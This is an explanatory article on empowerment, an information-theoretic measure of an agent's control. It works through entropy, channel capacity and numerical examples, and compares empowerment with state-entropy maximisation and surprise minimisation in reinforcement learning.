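# Empowerment as outcome variety plus predictability, and as a measure of power

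## Entropy, surprise and empowerment: the background

Empowerment is a measure from information theory, expressed in bits, of how much an agent can determine what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a program moving through a simulated maze. Its empowerment is zero when its actions don't affect what it will sense, and rises with the number of different results it can reliably bring about. Researchers in artificial life introduced the measure in 2005, and it has since been used in machine learning and in theories of how people explore.

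One can write empowerment as the variety of results an agent's actions can produce, minus the uncertainty about the result that remains once the agent has chosen an action. This form appears to combine two older ideas about what might drive an agent with no particular goal: a preference for variety and a preference for predictability.

### The quantities

Information theory began in 1948 with Claude Shannon's work on sending messages over noisy lines. Its basic quantity is the surprise of a single event, −log2 p, where p is the event's probability. An event that is certain to happen has a surprise of 0 bits, heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, and an event with one chance in eight has 3 bits.

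Entropy is average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

*Empowerment*, an overview of the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), also describes the entropy of X as the uncertainty about X before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3.32 bits, an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026). Entropy therefore grows with the number of possible outcomes and with how evenly the probability is spread over them.

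The remaining quantities need two variables. Imagine a panel with four buttons and four lamps, badly wired, so that each button lights its own lamp half the time and the next lamp along the other half (the last button's "next" lamp is the first one). Call the button A and the lamp that lights S'. If someone presses all four buttons equally often, each lamp lights a quarter of the time, and the outcome entropy H(S') is 2 bits. An observer who knows which button went down still faces an even choice between two lamps. That leftover uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(S'|A), and here it is 1 bit. The mutual information between button and lamp is the difference:

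I(A;S') = H(S') − H(S'|A) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

Mutual information is symmetric. Seeing the lamp removes exactly as much uncertainty about the button as knowing the button removes about the lamp.

Mutual information also depends on how someone chooses buttons. Someone who only ever presses the first button sees one of two lamps at random, so H(S') is 1 bit, H(S'|A) is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of pressing could achieve. For this panel the capacity is 1 bit. Pressing all the buttons equally often achieves it, and so does choosing between the first and third with equal probability, since those two never light the same lamp. Capacity depends only on the wiring, which is described by the probabilities p(s'|a). When the wiring is noisy, people usually compute capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto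 algorithm. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over the actions, shifts weight towards those whose results differ most from the average result, and repeats until the value settles.

### A utility without a task

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used channel capacity to measure an agent's control. People who build adaptive systems, or breed them with evolutionary algorithms, have to design and adjust a new utility function for each system and task to score situations as better or worse. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature and sugar levels within bounds, but different lineages have had to evolve their own lists of variables. Klyubin and colleagues hypothesised that one function could serve every species. It would be local, so an animal could use it without a long history or a complete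 picture of the world, and universal, so the same formula would apply to any body in any niche. Eight years later, Salge and colleagues still did not regard the evidence for this conjecture about evolution as conclusive.

The candidate came from comparing specific utilities. Sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account have little in common physically, yet each gives its holder more options. Players of the board game Othello already use a crude version of the idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that counting actions doesn't work in general, because different actions can lead to the same result and the same action can lead to different results. Channel capacity accounts for both. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagined an agent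 with a hundred actions whose results it cannot tell apart. That agent has no control. An agent that can reliably put the world into either of two states it can distinguish has 1 bit of empowerment.

The definition treats the agent's actions as the message, the world as the noisy line and the agent's own sensor as the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S')

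S' is the outcome, the state or observation that the actions may influence. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately measure it at the agent's own sensor. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it, directly or indirectly. The sensor also determines which results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right produces the same outcome if the outcome is only the page then showing, but different outcomes if it includes the feel of the moving hand. Anyone who applies the measure has to choose what the outcome includes, and the empowerment value depends on that choice.

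### Looking several steps ahead

A single action often reaches too little of the world to tell one place from another, so the 2005 papers let the agent send a whole sequence. With n actions starting at time t, and the sensor reading taken after the last of them, n-step empowerment is

E_n = max over p(a_t, …, a_{t+n−1}) of I(A_t, …, A_{t+n−1}; S_{t+n})

The number n is the horizon. Suppose an agent on an unbounded square grid can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and senses its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Its moves never fail, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that count, which is 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 bits for two, and 5.93 bits for five.

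Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment in the cells around it, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's final position as well as its own. When they removed the pushable box's position from the agent's sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits in every cell. The formula has no term for boxes, so these differences came entirely from the dynamics of the world and what the agent could perceive of them.

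Belikov describes a case in which empowerment measured over one step is zero. A machine accepts two binary actions. After the first it shows 0 whatever the agent did, and after the second it shows 1 if the two actions differed and 0 if they matched. If the agent picks at random and forgets its first action, neither action alone carries any information about the next reading, but the two together carry 1 bit about the second reading. Adding up one-step values can therefore miss control that comes from several actions together.

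In this original form, called open loop, the agent commits to its action sequence in advance and observes the result only at the end. Capdepuy later let the agent react to what it observes along the way, and replaced mutual information with directed information, which relates each observation only to the actions that came before it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extend that version to any window of actions and any window of observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) builds on their version. Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react would make little difference in most scenarios and take far more computation, and most of the work they surveyed used the open-loop form.

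### Three uses of one word

Strictly speaking, empowerment is a property of a state and its dynamics. With the world in state s, it is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S'|s)

and it does not matter who occupies the state or how they behave there. Belikov takes the central cell of a small grid with four moves, each leading to a different neighbour, and finds 2 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body.

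Fixing the state in this way can greatly change the value of empowerment. Suppose two buttons are wired to two lamps, with the wires straight in half of all situations and crossed in the other half. If the wiring is averaged over all situations, the choice of button gives no information about which lamp lights, so empowerment is zero. Within any single situation, it is one bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, points out that an agent can only prefer one place to another using state-specific empowerment.

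Researchers who train agents often use a different quantity, the mutual information achieved by the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions). Belikov calls this "on-policy empowerment". It can never exceed E(s) and may be much lower. For example, an agent that always steps upwards from the central cell achieves 0 bits there, though the cell's empowerment is still 2 bits. In practice, researchers usually estimate even this quantity. One common method trains a second model to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after, and rewards the agent when that model gives the action a higher probability than the policy did. On average, this reward doesn't exceed the mutual information the policy achieves, so it doesn't exceed E(s) either. A low estimate may therefore mean that the position offers little control, that the policy is monotonous, or that the second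 model predicts actions poorly.

An agent that seeks out states of high empowerment would walk to the central cell, but once there it need not try all four exits. Salge and colleagues state that the agent does not act according to the action distribution that attains the capacity. It works out how it could affect the world but does not go on to do all of those things. Belikov uses "empowerment maximisation" more broadly, to mean training a policy both to visit states of high capacity and to approach that capacity in its own behaviour. In the central cell, that would mean using all four exits equally often. Evolution could also raise empowerment by altering the body. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example in 2005 of an animal that lives without light and whose senses take resources to maintain. It would come under pressure to lose its eyes, since they register none of the effects of its actions.

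### The two drives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a person normally has to write the reward for the task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) surveys the alternatives called intrinsic motivation, in which an agent does something for its own sake and computes the reward from its own experience. Two of these alternatives have opposing objectives.

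State-entropy maximisation rewards spread. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent might usefully learn when nobody has given it a reward, and proposed a policy that visits the possible states as evenly as it can. Every policy π produces some distribution d_π over states, in which later visits count for less, and the objective is

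max over π of H(d_π)

The entropy of an agent's visits is 3 bits if it divides them evenly among eight rooms and 0 if it never leaves the first room. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Kulkarni (2026) aims to maximize the entropy of the distribution that the agent's visits settle into in the long run.

Surprise minimisation rewards familiarity. In the method of Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, the agent keeps a statistical model p_θ of the states it has met so far in the current episode, and each new state earns

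r(s_t) = log p_θ(s_t)

with the model as it stood just before s_t arrived. In bits, a state to which the model gives a probability of one half earns −1, and a state with a probability of one sixteenth earns −4. Over an episode, maximising these rewards pushes down an upper bound on the entropy of the states the agent passes through. The inspiration is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, on which organisms survive by finding stable niches and controlling their surroundings so as to meet little that is unexpected. The drive does not have to produce idleness. Berseth and colleagues picture a robot in changeable weather that builds itself a shelter, putting up with unfamiliar states during the work for the sake of steady ones afterwards.

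Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, write the two drives as the same reward with opposite signs, log p_θ for the agent that avoids surprise and −log p_θ for the agent that pursues it. Both have well-known failures. An agent that seeks variety can get stuck in front of a source of pure noise, the "noisy TV", which keeps producing new random pictures, while an agent that seeks predictability can withdraw to a "dark room" where nothing happens. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) formally defines the dark room as a state whose observations have the lowest possible entropy, and the surprise minimiser tested in *Information is Power* (2021) often retreated to such a state.

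### Synthesis, and power

Empowerment seems to avoid both traps. Static on a screen adds to the outcome entropy, but it adds just as much to the entropy that remains given the action, so it cancels. A room where nothing changes whatever the agent does scores zero. Empowerment could therefore be read as a natural synthesis of the two drives, a preference for variety that an agent's own actions predict, but the definitions give some reason to doubt this, and it may only share their vocabulary. State entropy and surprise both concern the states an agent actually visits, while empowerment concerns what it could do from its current state. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a complement to exploration methods, good for picking out favourable states once the agent knows how its surroundings respond.

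The other question is whether empowerment, which counts the bits between actions and outcomes, captures power any better than other formal measures do. Klyubin and colleagues had social and political cases in mind from the start, as well as grid worlds. They wrote that someone who does not know what to do does well to choose actions that lead to more status, money, power and control. Abel and colleagues count safety and alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions, among the areas where empowerment has framed key issues. Some competing measures of power average the best result an agent could secure under many different reward functions, and others add up its chances of attaining many different goals.

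## How the two terms trade off: the algebra and worked cases

The two entropies in the formula for empowerment come from comparing two surprises. Suppose an agent takes action a and outcome s' follows. Someone who knows how often the agent uses each action, but did not see which one it used this time, has a surprise of −log2 p(s'). Someone who saw the action has a surprise of −log2 p(s'|a). Knowing the action therefore saves

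log2 p(s'|a) − log2 p(s')

bits on this occasion. Mutual information is the average saving, in which each pair of action and outcome counts in proportion to its probability, p(a)p(s'|a).

Belikov gets from this average to the two entropies by treating the logarithms separately. The average of −log2 p(s'|a) over all pairs is H(S'|A), by definition. The average of −log2 p(s') runs over the same pairs, but the action does not appear inside the logarithm, so one can add up over the actions first. Since Σ p(a)p(s'|a), summed over actions, is just p(s'), what remains is −Σ p(s') log2 p(s'), which is H(S'). Putting the two together gives

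I(A;S') = Σ p(a)p(s'|a) [log2 p(s'|a) − log2 p(s')] = H(S') − H(S'|A)

On the badly wired panel of four buttons, each lamp has a probability of one quarter overall and one half once the button is known, so every press saves exactly 1 bit. In other worlds the saving varies between occasions and can be negative, because an action is sometimes followed by an outcome that it made less likely. But the average saving is never negative, so H(S') is always at least as large as H(S'|A).

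### One number, two readings

Bayes' rule says that p(s'|a)/p(s') equals p(a|s')/p(a). The saving on each occasion is therefore also log2 p(a|s') − log2 p(a), and averaging it gives a mirror form:

I(A;S') = H(A) − H(A|S')

In this form, a high value requires varied actions that can be worked out afterwards from the outcome. The two forms always give the same value, but their individual terms can differ. For example, an electrician could repair the panel so that each button lights only its own lamp, and add a display that shows a random number from 1 to 8 after every press. If the outcome includes the display and the agent presses all the buttons equally often, H(S') is 5 bits and H(S'|A) is 3 bits, so both variety and unpredictability look high. The mirror form gives 2 − 0 because the outcome identifies the button. If the electrician then removes the display and gives each lamp a second,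 identical button, H(S') − H(S'|A) is 2 − 0, while H(A) − H(A|S') is 3 − 1. Empowerment is 2 bits on both panels.

Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, interpret the two leftover entropies. H(S'|A) is sensory information that the agent can't act on, such as the position of a box it can see but not move. H(A|S') is action that the agent can't perceive, such as pushing a box whose position its sensors don't register. Only what the agent can both act on and perceive counts towards empowerment.

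The two forms together show that empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, because H(A) can't, or the logarithm of the number of outcomes, because H(S') can't. They also make it harder to infer a motive from the formula. An agent that increases its mutual information can be described as seeking varied outcomes that follow reliably from its actions, or equally as seeking varied actions that can be identified from their outcomes. The value is the same either way, so a claim that the agent "wants" predictability needs evidence beyond the identity.

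Because mutual information is symmetric, it also doesn't distinguish influence from correlation. Belikov imagines a dealer who draws random cards and stacks them on a table while a robot waves left for a red card and right for a black one. After k cards, anyone who looks through the stack can tell exactly how the robot waved, so the mutual information between waves and stack is k bits, although the robot has had no effect on the stack. Salge and colleagues rule out such cases by defining the channel p(s'|a) as the probability of s' when an outside intervention sets the action to a, regardless of what led up to it. If the robot is made to wave at random, the mutual information between its waves and the cards drops to zero.

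### How the maximum balances the terms

Empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, so it depends on how each entropy changes with the distribution p(a). Each action a has a fixed amount of noise h(a), the entropy of the outcomes that follow it. H(S'|A) is the average of these amounts, Σ p(a)h(a), so it changes linearly as the agent moves probability from one action to another.

H(S') follows a curve. Suppose two habits of acting produce different distributions of outcomes. An agent that picks between the habits at random produces a blend of the two distributions, and the entropy of the blend is at least the average of the two entropies and usually higher. This property makes H(S') concave. Subtracting a straight line from a concave function leaves it concave, so mutual information has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. Several habits may tie for the maximum. On the original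 panel, pressing all four buttons equally often and alternating between the first and third both gave the maximum of 1 bit.

The top of the hill has a recognisable signature. Write

d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log2 [p(s'|a)/p(s')]

for the average saving on the occasions when the agent takes action a. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the outcomes of that one action depart from the agent's average outcomes. Mutual information is Σ p(a)d(a). At the maximum, every action in use has the same d(a), equal to the empowerment, and no unused action has a larger one. If one action had a higher value than another, the agent could gain by moving a little probability towards it. (The move also changes p(s'), but for a small move the effects of that change cancel.)

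Equivalently, d(a) is the average of −log2 p(s') over the action's outcomes, minus the noise h(a). A noisy action can therefore be worth using if it leads to outcomes that the agent's other actions seldom produce.

Each round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes p(s') and then d(a) for each action, multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescales the results to sum to one. The probabilities can settle only when all the actions still in use have the same d(a), since otherwise they would be multiplied by different factors. Salge and colleagues note that any starting distribution works if it gives every action some probability, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero.

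The amount of computation rises quickly with the horizon. An agent with five moves has 3,125 sequences of five steps, and the algorithm treats each sequence as a separate action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a version for continuous outcomes in which the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, and 3,125 squared is almost ten million.

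### A safe lever and a risky one

A machine with two levers is small enough to work through completely. The safe lever always gives outcome 0. The risky lever gives outcome 1 half the time and outcome 0 otherwise. If a share q of the pulls go to the risky lever, outcome 1 has probability q/2. The safe lever has no noise and the risky one has 1 bit, so H(S'|A) is q bits.

| Share of pulls on the risky lever | H(S') | H(S'\|A) | Mutual information |
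|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.469 | 0.2 | 0.269 |
| 40% | 0.722 | 0.4 | 0.322 |
| 50% | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 60% | 0.881 | 0.6 | 0.281 |
| 80% | 0.971 | 0.8 | 0.171 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximized only outcome entropy would always pull the risky lever. It would get a full bit of variety, but all of it would come from chance, so its mutual information would be 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that minimized only H(S'|A) would always pull the safe lever, and its mutual information would be 0 − 0 = 0. Pursuing either term alone therefore gives no control, and mutual information is highest when the agent mixes the two levers.

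As q grows, the slope of H(S') falls, while the slope of H(S'|A) stays constant. The two slopes are equal at q = 0.4, where outcome 0 is four times as likely as outcome 1. Outcome 1 then has a probability of 0.2, and empowerment is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits.

Both levers have the same d(a) at this point. For the safe lever, it is log2(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits. The risky lever gives each outcome half the time. Knowing the lever increases the observer's surprise at outcome 0 by 0.678 bits and reduces it at outcome 1 by 1.322 bits, so the average reduction is again 0.322 bits. The mirror form, H(A) − H(A|S'), gives the same total, 0.971 − 0.649 = 0.322 bits. H(A|S') is above zero because an observer who sees outcome 1 can be certain which lever the agent pulled, but one who sees outcome 0 can't.

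Blahut–Arimoto starts from an even split and moves gradually towards this answer. At first d(a) is 0.415 for the safe lever and 0.208 for the risky one, so the algorithm shifts probability towards the safe lever. The risky lever's share falls from 50% to 46.4%, then to 44.1% and 42.6%, approaching 40%.

The optimum still uses the risky lever often even when the lever is unreliable. If the lever produces outcome 1 nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.763 bits and the lever's best share is about 46%. At one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.055 bits, but the best share is still about 37%. The share stays high because the risky lever is the only way to get outcome 1. If it were never used, p(1) would be zero, and the possible saving from an action that could produce outcome 1 would be infinite.

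Noise counts against an action more when reliable actions already lead to the same outcomes. Suppose the machine has one lever that always gives 0, one that always gives 1, and a third that gives either at random. Always using the third lever achieves the maximum outcome entropy, 1 bit, and so does using the other two equally often. Only the second strategy achieves 1 bit of mutual information. At that optimum, the random lever has a d(a) of zero, and the agent never uses it.

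### Worlds without noise

In a deterministic world each action has exactly one outcome, so H(S'|A) is zero for every action distribution. Empowerment is then the largest outcome entropy the agent can achieve. Entropy is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by dividing its probability evenly among the outcomes. This gives

E = log2 (number of reachable outcomes)

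Salge and colleagues derive this result, which is why the cell counts on the earlier grid could be converted directly into bits. It also means that the predictability term makes no difference in many of the simplest demonstrations. In a deterministic grid world, an agent that seeks empowerment will rank every position in the same order as one that counts the places it could reach, so telling the two apart requires a world with noise.

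With noise, the count becomes an effective number of outcomes, which is 2 raised to the power of empowerment in bits. The machine with the safe and risky levers has two possible outcomes but an effective number of only 1.25. Jung and colleagues give a larger example, a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells. The taxi has six actions and moves in a random direction 20% of the time. Three steps allow 216 action sequences, but the effective number of outcomes ranges from about 5 to 16. It is generally higher in the centre than in the corners, and it rises near a waiting passenger, whom the taxi could pick up.

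### Why the maximum matters

Calculating mutual information for an agent that uses all its actions equally often is much easier than searching for the maximum, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If the agent picks among them evenly, it reaches state 2 one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. Mutual information is highest when the agent takes the action leading to state 2 half the time and divides the other half among the remaining actions in any way. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit, the correct value for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

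Adding duplicates of an action never changes the maximum, since an agent can treat a set of duplicates as one action. Duplicates can change the result of the even split, and longer horizons produce many of them. Jung and colleagues also work through a world with three states, in which state 3 is a dead end that no action can leave. From state 2 the agent has two actions with different results, so both methods give two effective outcomes over one step. Over five steps it has 32 action sequences, most of which lead to the dead end. The even split then gives 1.14 effective outcomes, while the maximum still gives 2.

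The maximum measures what is possible, so it can overstate what a particular agent is likely to achieve. A person facing 100 unlabelled switches, one of which opens the door, has 1 bit of empowerment over the door. If they don't know which switch it is and pick at random, they will fail 99 times in 100, and the figure for random choice, 0.08 bits, describes their situation better. Empowerment assumes that the agent, or whoever does the calculation, knows what each action does.

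### What the horizon changes

The two-action machine described earlier reports whether the agent's two binary actions differed. If the agent chooses both at random, the final reading has an entropy of 1 bit. When A is only the second action and the agent has forgotten the first, knowing A leaves the reading completely uncertain, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. When A is the pair of actions, knowing A determines the reading, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

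Both calculations use the same machine and have the same outcome entropy. The first action counts as noise when A includes only the second, and as part of the agent's choice when A includes both. How predictable an outcome is therefore depends on what counts as the action. Memory has a similar effect. If the agent remembers that its first action was 1, the second action alone determines the reading and contributes a full bit.

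The mirror form gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the pair, because the reading shows whether the actions matched but not what either action was. Belikov describes a variant in which the outcome includes every reading, not only the last. The extra readings cannot make the actions harder to recover, so the value is at least as large. For this machine it stays at 1 bit, because the first reading is always 0.

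A longer horizon doesn't always increase empowerment. From state 1 in the three-state world, the effective number of outcomes is 1.71 over one step, 2.17 over two and 2.02 over five. More steps give the agent more sequences to choose from, but also more chances for an action to fail at random. The action that keeps the agent in state 1 works 90% of the time, so five repetitions keep it there on only about 59% of attempts. Anyone comparing positions therefore has to state the horizon.

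### Continuous outcomes

Positions, angles and speeds can take any value within a range, so the sum in the definition of entropy becomes an integral over a probability density:

h(S') = −∫ p(s') log2 p(s') ds'

This quantity is called differential entropy. As Shannon explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), it measures randomness relative to a coordinate system, whereas discrete entropy, the entropy of a list of outcomes, measures randomness in absolute terms. Differential entropy is negative for a distribution confined to less than one unit of length, area or volume.

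Suppose a one-metre track is divided into ten slots, each 10 centimetres wide, and a robot lands at a uniformly random point within the slot it chooses. If it chooses all ten equally often, its position is spread evenly over the metre. With position measured in metres, h(S') is 0 bits and h(S'|A) is −3.32 bits. In centimetres, they are 6.64 and 3.32 bits. The difference is 3.32 bits in both cases, which is the base-2 logarithm of ten, the number of slots.

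The cancellation occurs because the saving on each occasion is a difference of logarithms, log2 p(s'|a) − log2 p(s'). Changing the units multiplies both densities at s' by the same factor, which the subtraction removes. This also holds for a nonlinear change of coordinates, where the factor varies with the outcome but doesn't depend on the action.

For continuous outcomes, the size of each term isn't meaningful by itself, because it depends on the unit of measurement. In centimetres, the robot's outcome entropy is twice its outcome entropy given actions, but in metres it isn't. Only the difference between the two is the same in every unit. The effect of the unit cancels only if the two terms have equal weight, so proposals that weight them differently give results that depend on the unit.

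### Keeping the value finite

The standard worked case for continuous outcomes is the Gaussian channel, in which the outcome is the action plus random noise:

S' = A + noise

The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance N, and the average of A² may not exceed a limit P, usually called the power. ("Power" here has its engineering meaning.) The outcome entropy given actions is the entropy of the noise alone:

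h(S'|A) = ½ log2(2πeN)

The noise is independent of the action, so the outcome's variance can be at most P + N. Shannon showed that among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The largest possible outcome entropy is therefore

h(S') = ½ log2(2πe(P + N))

and the agent achieves it by drawing its actions from a bell curve with variance P. Subtracting gives

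E = ½ log2(1 + P/N)

With P = 15 and N = 1, the two entropies are 4.05 and 2.05 bits and empowerment is 2 bits. If the unit of length becomes ten times larger, the entropies fall to 0.73 and −1.27 bits, but empowerment is still 2 bits because it depends only on the ratio P/N, which has no units.

Empowerment can also become infinite under this formula. As the noise shrinks towards zero, h(S'|A) goes to minus infinity and the difference grows without limit. An agent that could set and read back a real number exactly could store any amount of information in its decimal places. The value also grows without limit as P increases, and Belikov warns that an agent trained on such a reward will learn to make its actions ever larger. A finite answer needs either noise and a limit on the actions, or a limited range of outcomes and a stated resolution for telling them apart.

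Restricting the agent to a finite list of actions keeps empowerment finite, but states can still have nearly identical scores. In a simulation without noise, nearly every action sequence ends at a slightly different point, so each state scores close to the logarithm of the number of sequences. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to otherwise deterministic simulated machines. They suggest interpreting the noise as the limited precision of the agent's actions or sensors.

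Dividing the outcomes into bins is an alternative, but the edges of the bins can create differences that aren't in the world. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 the agent can't leave its bin, but from 1.5 it can reach two bins, so it appears to have more empowerment there, although the line is the same everywhere. If the rounding described a real sensor, the difference would be real too. Very small bins cause another error when estimating the probabilities from samples, because with only a few samples in each bin, every action can seem to have its own outcome.

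In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) define "ε-empowerment", which measures outcomes at a stated resolution ε or with a stated model of the noise. They require anyone who compares systems to report that choice and hold it fixed. The size of the effect justifies this requirement, since making the noise ten times narrower when P is much larger than N adds about 3.3 bits to the Gaussian channel for every dimension the agent controls. They also replace the limit on the size of actions with an energy budget, so that empowerment becomes a curve showing how many bits the agent can achieve for each amount of energy.

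Fixing these settings makes a comparison consistent, but a different setting may still reverse it. Suppose that in one state an agent controls a single dimension very well, with

E = ½ log2(1 + 4P)

and that in another state it controls two dimensions half as well. If it divides its power evenly between them, which is the best division here, its empowerment is log2(1 + P). At P = 1 the single dimension is better, by 1.16 bits to 1. At P = 10 the two dimensions are better, by 3.46 bits to 2.68. The order changes at P = 2. Since only the ratio of power to noise matters, a more precise sensor could reverse the ranking in the same way.

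Salge and colleagues found such reversals in a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Agents that seek empowerment typically swing the pendulum up and hold it upright. But with one choice of time step, raising the power limit created a new ridge of high empowerment around the position where the pendulum hangs straight down, and with some combinations of time step and power limit, the agent left it hanging there.

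## Whether the two terms are the same as the two drives

The definitions don't support reading the two terms of H(S') − H(S'|A) as the two drives, mainly because an agent that minimises surprise lowers a different entropy from H(S'|A), the one that empowerment subtracts.

### Surprise with and without the action

Of the two observers described earlier, the outsider sees only the agent's outcomes, while the insider also knows its actions. Their average surprises are H(S') and H(S'|A), respectively.

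In the surprise-minimising method of Berseth and colleagues, the agent's model of its past states ignores its actions, so its reward rises as an outsider who doesn't know those actions becomes less surprised. Empowerment subtracts only the surprise of an insider who knows the actions.

Rearranging the formula for mutual information shows how much this matters:

H(S') = H(S'|A) + I(A;S')

The outsider's surprise is the sum of noise, which even the insider can't predict, and the variety the agent produces through its own choices. Surprise minimisation penalises both equally. Someone who picks one of four doors at random each morning, and always arrives where the door leads, causes the outsider 2 bits of surprise. So does someone whom a faulty lift delivers to one of four floors at random. State-entropy maximisation rewards both people equally, while empowerment counts only the variety that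 comes from choices.

Surprise minimisation can still require a lot of control. Berseth and colleagues distinguish stable environments, where little happens unless the agent acts, from unstable ones such as the game Tetris, where new blocks keep arriving and pile up in new arrangements. An agent that seeks novelty can simply watch an unstable environment, but one that minimises surprise has to learn to keep it in order.

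The panel with two buttons and two lamps, whose wires are straight in half of all situations and crossed in the other half, shows how this use of control differs from empowerment. Suppose the agent can see the wiring and always presses whichever button lights the left lamp. Its outcome entropy is zero, which is ideal for surprise minimisation. Its empowerment is 1 bit in every situation, because it could light either lamp. But the mutual information it achieves is zero, because within each situation it always presses the same button. The agent needs control to keep its surprise low, but surprise minimisation rewards it only for using that control to produce the same outcome every time.

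### Adding the two drives

The two drives use the same reward with opposite signs. If an agent receives both rewards with equal weight, from the same model p of its past states, they cancel at every step:

−log p(s) + log p(s) = 0

On average this is H(S) − H(S) = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer any behaviour to any other. Unequal weights don't help, because with weights α for variety and β for familiarity, the total is (α − β)H(S), which is the more heavily weighted drive with a smaller weight. With weights of 3 and 1, for example, the agent would rank behaviours in the same order as under state-entropy maximisation alone. No choice of weights produces mutual information, because actions don't appear in H(S).

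Anyone who wants to combine the drives therefore has to separate them. Hugessen and colleagues separate them in time, by having their agent select one drive at the start of each episode. The agent learns to favour whichever drive moves the entropy of its visited states further from that of an agent acting at random. In mutual information, the two entropies are of the same outcomes at the same time, but they differ in what the observer knows.

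### Three rooms

Three rooms illustrate the disagreement. The table assumes the agent uses all the actions available in each room equally often, which here also maximizes the mutual information.

| Room | H(S') | H(S'\|A) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, each leading to a different place | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A screen that shows one of 16 pictures at random, whatever button the agent presses | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
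| A sealed room where nothing changes | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises state entropy would choose the screen. An agent that minimises surprise would choose the sealed room, though it could also avoid surprise by always using the same door in the room with four doors. An agent that minimises only H(S'|A) would be indifferent between the doors and the sealed room, because the insider can predict everything in both. Only an agent that maximises empowerment would choose the doors over both other rooms.

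The second term differs from surprise minimisation because the two rank the rooms differently. The screen is worst under both, but free use of the four doors carries a penalty of 2 bits under surprise minimisation and none under the second term.

Suppose an engineer rewires the screen so that the agent has 16 buttons and each one brings up its own picture. H(S') is still 4 bits, but H(S'|A) falls to zero, and empowerment rises to 4 bits, twice that of the room with the doors. If the agent presses the buttons at random, the outsider sees the same stream of pictures as before. The rewiring would not affect either of the original drives, because both depend only on what the outsider sees.

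### Which noise counts

Suppose the engineer instead puts the random screen in the room with four doors, so that the agent sees a picture as well as the place it reaches. The outcome then has a part C, which depends on the door, and a part N, which is independent of both the door and the place. Entropies of independent parts add up, so

H(S') = H(C) + H(N)

H(S'|A) = H(C|A) + H(N)

and when one is subtracted from the other, H(N) disappears. In this room the sum is 6 − 4 = 2 bits, the same as without the screen. An agent that maximises empowerment would therefore be indifferent to the screen, although it makes most of what the agent sees unpredictable. A surprise minimiser would pay 4 bits for it at every step.

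Noise lowers empowerment only when it blurs the effects of actions, so empowerment also can't be described as a general preference for predictable surroundings. Suppose the screen is gone, but half the time the chosen door fails and the agent ends up in one of the four places at random. It then reaches the intended place 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. H(S'|A) is 1.55 bits, so empowerment falls to 0.45 bits. H(S') is still 2 bits, so the outsider would notice no difference. The independent screen, by contrast, tripled H(S') without reducing control.

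*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) finds the same relationship in a simulated ring-shaped world where the agent's movements sometimes slip. The agent's median empowerment over two steps rises with each level of a skill that reduces the slipping.

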